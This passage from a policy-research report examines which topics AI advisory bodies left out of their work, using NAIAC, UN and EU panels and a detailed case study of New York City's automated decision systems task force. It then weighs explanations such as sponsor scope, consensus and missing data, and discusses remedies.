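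Of the good results, the one for enforcement is the least certain. The defence commission proposed oversight but no legal limits. The UN advisory body deferred enforcement, and its terms mentioned a possible agency but didn't specify that it would enforce anything. If the body was in fact asked for advice on enforcement, the score falls to two out of three. If the defence commission's missing limits also count against it, the score falls to one.

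### When a dropped topic counts as systematic

A topic can be counted as systematically dropped if at least three mandates named it and fewer than half of the bodies given those mandates addressed it. Three mandates is a low threshold, but it excludes patterns based on a single committee.

- **Meets the rule:** none of the nine topics.
- **Does not meet it:** job displacement and the future of work, and funding and investment. Even if the narrow answers counted only as mentions, each would score two out of three.
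- **Too few cases:** military use, enforcement, general AI, review of the sponsor's programme, and police use.
- **Never requested:** prohibitions and environmental cost.

A stricter coder who made both of the judgements described above could move enforcement into the top group, but no other topic. The case for a systematic pattern of dropped topics is therefore weak, partly because the bodies did most of what sponsors asked and partly because sponsors so rarely asked about these topics. Nobody knows how the other eight bodies would have handled a direct question about general AI.

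### What larger samples show

Several studies have coded much larger sets of AI documents for missing topics, which helps establish whether the gaps in these nine mandates are common elsewhere. They cannot show that anyone dropped a topic, because none compares a document with its authors' instructions.

The two best-known studies predate ChatGPT. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. Two people separately scored each document's coverage of 25 topics as absent, minor or substantive, then settled their differences. Public bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, compared with 15.5 for non-governmental organisations and 12 for companies, and put more emphasis than either on unemployment and economic growth. General AI and existential threats were among the six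 least-covered topics, and most of the documents that did discuss them described these concerns as uncertain or unrealistic. The researchers also considered scoring the documents' plans for monitoring and evaluation, but decided against it largely because so few documents had any.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and generally counted a topic only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. The future of employment appeared in eight, and hidden costs such as energy and low-paid data labelling appeared in one. A later version of the paper covered 22 guidelines and had similar results, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

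Hagendorff found no discussion of existential threats or dangerous general AI in any guideline. This is hard to accept, because the sample included OpenAI's Charter, which is about developing general AI safely. Hagendorff also wrote that real experts tended to find the idea of strong AI "rather absurd". Expert opinion has changed a lot since 2019, so the finding is best read as evidence about that period.

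In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 countries and coded the 74 national ones, including updates, that were public and in English. They listed the goals, approaches and principles found in the texts and recorded which ones each strategy contained. Support for research appeared in 71 strategies and ethical use in 68, but human rights were a goal in only 23. One supporting passage was enough for a strategy to count, so these figures are weak evidence of how thoroughly the strategies covered each topic.

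*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly 684 American federal documents covered 24 risks. The documents dated from January 2020 to January 2026 and included bills that never became law. A language model rated the coverage, after the team compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. "Good" coverage required clear governance measures, typically at least a paragraph. For each risk mentioned, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached that level.

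| Topic | Schiff and colleagues, 112 documents | Hagendorff, 21 guidelines | Faveri and Bhasin, 74 strategies | Hung and colleagues, 684 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI or loss of control | Among the six least-covered topics | 0 | – | AI pursuing its own goals: 38 mention it, 10 with good coverage |
| Jobs | Stressed by public bodies | 8 | – | Inequality and job quality: 36 mention them, 7 with good coverage |
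| Environmental cost | – | 1, with other hidden costs | – | 38 mention it, 2 with good coverage |
| National security | – | – | A goal in 15 | 415 mention the sector, 282 with good coverage |
| Law and regulation | Over half of public documents engage with law in detail | – | An approach in fewer than 30 | – |

The environment is the clearest example of a gap that extends well beyond these advisory bodies. It was missing from all nine mandates, appeared in one of 21 early guidelines, and was covered well in two of 684 federal documents. The gap existed before most of the bodies started work. But Hung and colleagues caution that a topic missing from AI documents may still fall under general laws, and environmental law is an obvious example.

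The evidence on jobs is mixed. Public bodies in the older sample stressed unemployment, while only about 5 per cent of the federal documents mentioned inequality or job quality. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the categories differ and many federal documents deal with narrow matters such as procurement. As with the federal documents, few of the 84 federal and provincial initiatives in a Canadian review addressed training or social and workforce development, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how adults might judge Canada's new strategy.

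National security is mentioned in 61 per cent of the American documents, but only 20 per cent of national strategies make it a goal. A likely explanation is that governments write about defence in separate documents, as Faveri and Bhasin suggest for the strategies. This would also explain why sponsors assigned military AI to specialised bodies and excluded it from the mandates of general ones.

### What the bodies added without being asked

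The table has 22 plus signs, compared with 13 cells in which the sponsor had named the topic. The comparison makes the bodies look better than it should, because a passing remark is enough for a plus but not for an A. Still, several of these experts raised awkward subjects unprompted, so it is difficult to argue that they generally avoided them.

Weapons and prohibitions came up most often. NAIAC, whose duties do not include military AI, warned in its 2024 findings on safety that automated targeting could create psychological distance between operators and the consequences of their actions. In its earlier findings on future risks, it relayed experts' suggestions to prohibit AI systems designed to harm people and to require "kill switches". The UN advisory body went further and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The defence commission argued against a ban.

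Some bodies also criticised their sponsors or addressed urgent events. The Swedish commissioners faulted the country's political leadership on AI, though none of their tasks required it. The American defence commission wrote a series of special papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, according to NSCAI. The catch-all item in its mandate allowed this.

Extra topics can displace required ones. For example, the law-enforcement part of NAIAC's 2025 draft covered crimes that people commit with AI instead of the required topic of police facial recognition.

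Of the topics that panels added to their mandates, loss of control over AI is the one whose treatment has changed most. In 2019 the EU group confined long-term risks to a footnote, but in September 2026 the UN scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. The General Assembly had asked the panel only to assess "risks", yet the brief covered in depth much of what NAIAC had been specifically asked to address and had not.

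## Why topics are dropped

Across the nine coded mandates, only the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) dropped any items, and it dropped four. Because there are so few outright omissions, a good explanation should also account for answers that a body weakened and topics that no sponsor requested. Seven explanations are common, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
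|---|---|
| The sponsor sets or narrows the scope | Gaps in the published work match gaps in the mandate |
| Members have to agree | Disputed topics survive in vaguer words, and early drafts are firmer than final texts |
| Membership favours some interests | Bodies avoid proposals that would burden the groups with the most seats |
| The body lacks data, staff or time | Omissions cluster in items that depend on information the body could not get |
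| A change of government ends the work | Omissions fall in work that was unfinished at the changeover |
| Nobody checks the mandate afterwards | Bodies that must account for each item drop fewer |
| Members judged an item premature or better handled elsewhere | The body states this and gives a reason |

New York City's task force on automated decision systems is a good test of whether missing data causes omissions, because some of its members said publicly what they had requested from the city and not received. The task force is not among the eleven bodies examined so far.

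### How New York's law lost its list of systems

The city's law defines an automated decision system as a computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps people make them. Cities use such systems for tasks such as assigning pupils to schools or predicting where crimes will occur.

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) traces the law back to a much stronger bill. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, proposed making agencies publish the source code of their systems. City officials doubted this was feasible and feared it would help people game the systems. A later draft would have made the mayor publish a list of every system in use and its purpose. After negotiations that December, the council removed every disclosure requirement and kept only a task force. It approved that version by 47 votes to 0, and the bill became law in January 2018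 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, but no power to demand information from agencies. It also expressly did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information or details that could interfere with police operations. The task force's 17 members and three chairs all served voluntarily alongside their jobs. The chairs were city officials, and some members came from agencies whose systems the task force was discussing, including the police.

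Mayor de Blasio published the report on 19 November 2019, 18 months and three days after announcing the task force. He had ten days to publish it once he received it, so the task force probably met its deadline.

### What the members could not obtain

Almost 11 months into the work, two task force members, the computing researchers Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the city council that despite numerous requests, the city "has not identified even a single system" (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). The city had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that these concerns could be valid, but argued that the task force could weigh them only if it knew basic details of actual systems.

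The members had also designed a form called the "ADS Card" for developers and operators to describe each system. According to the testimony, the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, and the reasons remained unclear. The day before the council hearing, the city suggested that two examples might follow at some point. Richardson recounts that at the hearing, the chairs revealed in their testimony that the city did not plan to produce a list.

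In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) blamed the law's definition of such systems, which was arguably broad enough to include spreadsheets and internet searches. Members discussed alternatives for months without agreeing on one. Some also doubted whether they could lawfully review real systems. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

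City agencies later listed their tools, which casts doubt on the idea that the definition made a list impossible. A week after the report came out, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their systems every year, and it became Local Law 35 of 2021. Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022 and 86 for 2025, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The law covers only tools that use AI or similar analysis, help to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affect the public. The city could have used a working definition like this in 2018. The lists may still be incomplete, since they rely on agencies to report their own tools, and the police department reported three.

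### What the task force answered

The table applies the same codes as the other cases to the six subjects in the law.

| Recommendations required on | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Criteria for choosing which systems to cover | Characteristics for ranking systems, such as effects on liberty and use of personal data | Answered |
| (b) A procedure for people to have a decision explained | An online portal, and guidelines for a new city office to write | Answered, narrowly |
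| (c) A procedure for detecting disproportionate effects on protected groups | Checks on outcomes and errors, under protocols for the new office to write | Answered, narrowly |
| (d) A procedure for addressing the resulting harm | Officials to meet promptly and draw up action plans | Answered, narrowly |
| (e) A process for giving the public information about each system | Agencies to report on their highest-priority systems first and publish where the law allows | Answered |
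| (f) Whether archiving systems and their data is feasible | Best practices on keeping data; the topic also appears in the chapter on unresolved matters | Passed on |

Coverage is five out of six, or 83 per cent. A stricter coder could count the three narrow answers as passed on too, because the task force left most of the details to the proposed office. That would reduce coverage to 33 per cent. The higher figure fits the wording of the law better, because the council had asked for recommendations on the "development and implementation" of each procedure, and assigning someone to develop a procedure is arguably such a recommendation. However, residents still had no new way to get an explanation in December 2019.

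Other gaps came from disagreement. Some members wanted the new office to have enforcement powers and others did not, so the task force left those powers out. Members sometimes discussed biometric systems, but the task force declined to single out any type of technology. It left the problem of vendors' trade secrets for further review. The task force admitted that in some cases "reaching consensus meant adopting more generalized recommendations."

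### The shadow report and the city's reply

*Confronting Black Boxes* is a "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, and more than 20 organisations endorsed it. It was written before the official report appeared, so it documents the process and offers alternative recommendations but does not review the final text.

Those recommendations are much more specific. Agencies would have to answer a request for an explanation within 20 days, or within five business days on critical matters such as welfare benefits. Vendors would have to document their training data and any tests for bias. The contributors did not have the city's list either, so its absence cannot fully explain why the official recommendations were so general. But the contributors' task was easier, because they didn't need the agreement of the agencies that would have to meet those deadlines.

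The AI Now Institute was also a party to the dispute. Its co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, sat on the task force, and the institute had earlier urged the chairs to take "a more liberal interpretation" of the mandate and recommend measures the city could act on immediately (AI Now Institute, 2019).

The mayor's office defended the official report, saying it reflected a consensus of 19 of the 20 members and chairs, according to PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019). A spokesperson also pointed to the four reviewed examples, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Neither point answers the complaint. Nineteen people can agree on a text because it is vague, and four examples are a small sample of what a city with dozens of agencies uses.

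The city responded more sharply to Albert Fox Cahn, a civil rights lawyer who had attended some meetings and accused it of "outright denials". A spokesperson said in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that Cahn had taken part in only three of several dozen sessions and misunderstood the law. That is a fair reason for caution about Cahn's account, but Stoyanovich and Barocas, who were appointed members, had made the same complaint about access.

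The New York case only partly supports the information explanation. The data existed in some form, and the people who controlled access to it worked for the government the task force was advising. The council had also given up the list before the task force existed.

### The sponsor's choice of scope

The scope of the mandates best explains the gaps that recur across several bodies. No sponsor of the nine coded bodies asked for a list of forbidden uses or for work on AI's environmental harm, and governments excluded military AI from two mandates.

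Some sponsors may prefer that a commission leave certain topics out. The political scientist Amy Zegart sorts presidential commissions into those that promote a president's agenda, those that gather information and those that build political agreement. A president who mainly wants agreement may be content for a commission to avoid a divisive topic. The Congressional Research Service lists as a standard criticism of commissions that Congress creates them to avoid making difficult decisions itself.

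Sponsors have limited control over a commission once it starts work. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), the political scientist Tama describes the commission that President Lyndon Johnson created after the Detroit riots of 1967. It blamed white institutions for the ghetto and implied that Johnson's social programmes were failing. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a statistical study of when Chilean governments appointed commissions after critical events from 1990 to 2022, argues that commissions help governments avoid blame, but that governments hold back from appointing them when giving experts authority is riskier than it is useful. If that is right, some awkward questions never reach a commission.

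Scope cannot explain NAIAC's omissions, because Congress had named those topics in the statute.

### The need to agree

The need for agreement best explains why bodies weaken their positions on topics that they do address. This explanation implies that earlier drafts should be firmer than final texts, as they were in two cases. The EU expert group's "red lines" became "critical concerns", and diplomats removed safeguards from the UN text on autonomous weapons on the last day of talks.

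Tama studied more than 50 US commissions on national security and found that over two-thirds issued unanimous final reports. Members spend many hours together in private, and they know that a unanimous report will have more influence. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks, said that members decided against minority opinions that would have reduced the report's impact. The US defence commission on AI had similar advice in its files, in a briefing on best practices that was among the records EPIC (2020) obtained. According to the briefing, a commission's credibility comes from its members' independence, stature and political diversity, and these count most when members recommend a course of action together.

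Disputed material can be lost even when panel members do not have to agree. Canada's task force members wrote separate reports, but by several accounts the government smoothed over their differences in its summary. The German commission printed 71 dissenting opinions and still left the future of social security to another body. NAIAC did not assess the government's strategic plan, and there is no sign that a dispute was the reason.

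### Whose interests the members share

Critics often blame dropped topics on a commission's membership, both in AI and in other fields. *Fixing the national security state*, a study of US crisis commissions, notes that these commissions frequently face accusations of being influenced by dominant interests. Such accusations are hard to prove because commissions seldom publish who argued for what.

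The evidence that company influence leads AI bodies to drop topics is mixed. Technology executives held a third of the seats on the US defence commission, which proposed no binding legal limits on AI. Two members of the EU group blamed industry for the loss of the red lines. Yet within three months the same group called for a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, and NAIAC, which had members from several large AI companies, asked for stronger enforcement of civil rights. Company influence also poorly explains NAIAC's failure to review federal spending, since an honest review would hardly have hurt the companies.

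In New York, the main concern was the city government's own interest in avoiding scrutiny, because agency officials both sat on the task force and led it. Government officials are prominent elsewhere too. Åse Gornitzka and Ulf Sverdrup found that national officials were the most common participants in the European Commission's expert groups. In Norway, Johan Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt found that academics have taken a growing share of seats on inquiry commissions since the 1970s. Because membership varies, complaints about "industry" or "experts" need to be checked against the list of members.

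### Data, staff and time

NAIAC did not judge the balance of federal AI funding, largely because spending data were missing. Missing data does not explain why it also said nothing about the strategic plan, which was public.

Lack of time more reliably reduces how deeply a panel covers its topics than how many it covers. Canada's task force covered all eight of its themes in about a month, and the Swedish commission's early finish mainly reduced the detail of its work. The best evidence that a tight schedule can remove a whole topic comes from the German work group that left out social security, citing lack of time.

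Delays before a body starts can matter as much as the length of its mandate. Tama found that commissions created by Congress have generally had less influence than those created by presidents, partly because Congress takes much longer to set up a panel and choose its members. Both US bodies on AI also started slowly, and each then missed its first statutory deadline.

### New governments and missing checks

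Changes of government mostly affect what happens to finished advice. The main result of New York's task force was the creation of a post for an algorithms policy officer. The city cut the post in 2022 under de Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, and moved its duties to the technology office, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The task force had finished two years earlier, so the change of mayor cannot explain anything missing from its report. Donald Trump's return to office likewise ended parts of the Biden programme that NAIAC had influenced, but by then NAIAC had already had more than two years to assess progress toward general AI.

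Work on a dropped topic can also resume. In November 2025, the New York City Council passed a package of bills to create an AI oversight office and a public directory of the systems it reviews (New York City Council, 2025). City & State counted this as at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own use of algorithms.

The lack of checks is harder to test as an explanation, because almost none of these bodies had to report on each item in its mandate. Too few did to show how much difference such a requirement would make. NAIAC's record suggests that a reminder alone does little, since the committee never assessed progress toward general AI, even after an advocacy group pointed out that its mandate required this.

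### Good reasons for leaving a topic out

Members sometimes leave out a question because they think nobody can answer it yet or another body should. Outsiders can take that reason seriously when the body gave it at the time. When the UN advisory body declined to design an AI agency, for example, it argued that treaty obligations should come first. NAIAC had a sound reason for leaving police use of AI out of its first report, because Congress had assigned that topic to a subcommittee.

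New York's task force also explained why it left archiving unresolved. A system consists of software, data and results, and members could not tell which parts the city could feasibly keep, for how long or at what cost. But on archiving, the law required only a finding on whether it was feasible, so a provisional answer, such as "feasible for documentation but not yet for data", would have met the requirement.

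NAIAC gave no comparable reason for not addressing the strategic plan or progress toward general AI, so readers cannot tell whether it chose to leave these topics out or overlooked them.

### Remedies and their costs

A sponsor that badly wants one question answered can give a body a narrow mandate. The US task force on a national research resource had one plan to write and delivered it. Research on other commissions also suggests that narrow mandates help, though it measures influence rather than completeness. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) analysed all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006 to test whether they had more effect when a crisis prompted them, when the executive branch created them and when their mandates were narrow.

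The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* summarises the results. Governments implemented about half the recommendations of narrow commissions that the executive created in response to a crisis. They generally adopted in full about 31 per cent of the recommendations of commissions without a crisis. The crisis may account for much of the difference, so the figures do not show the effect of narrowness alone. Dahl, who had doubted that commissions change policy, was "at least partly convinced" by Tama's book (*H-Diplo Roundtable Reviews*, 2012).

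Narrow mandates leave out more topics, and a government can write one to exclude a subject it wants to avoid. Giving each difficult topic its own body would prevent these omissions, but it would require more money and more experts.

Bodies could make omissions visible at little expense by publishing how they answered each item in their mandate. New York's task force did this voluntarily, in a table that matched its 27 detailed recommendations to the law's six items. Ten of the recommendations matched none of the items. But the table lists two recommendations under archiving, although the task force had listed archiving as unresolved a page earlier. A body that assesses its own work can make an unanswered item look answered, and members who must fill every row may add a token sentence for each. An outside reviewer, of the kind that science academies use, would catch some of this but delay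 the report. The body should also have to give a reason for each item it leaves unanswered.

Recorded dissent would have helped in New York, where members who favoured enforcement powers could have set out what those powers should be. It would let readers distinguish a topic that nobody considered from one that divided the members. But if Tama is right that unanimity persuades policymakers, a report with recorded dissent would have less influence on them. Members who can publish their own view may also try less hard to agree. And the option can go unused, as it did on the UN scientific panel. Publishing the rejected proposals without names would record what members disagreed about, with less damage to the appearance of unity.

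If sponsors had to reply, members would have a reason to write recommendations that officials can accept or reject. NAIAC was entitled to a reply but did not report receiving one, whereas the German government answered because members of parliament asked. A duty to reply therefore works better when someone has the standing to demand an answer. But replies take officials' time and can be formulaic, and a sponsor that expects to justify itself in public may ask easier questions or appoint more cautious members.

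None of these measures would have given New York's task force its list of systems. Richardson recommends that such bodies have the authority to obtain information about all existing systems, without special exemptions, and a budget for independent experts. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the New York council for similar legal authority and, if necessary, more time. Strong powers bring disputes over confidentiality and may be hard to enact, since the council removed even milder disclosure rules before passing its law. An easier option is for agencies to compile the list before the experts first meet. That would delay the start and let officials decide what to include, but the experts could spend their first months on the questions in their mandate.
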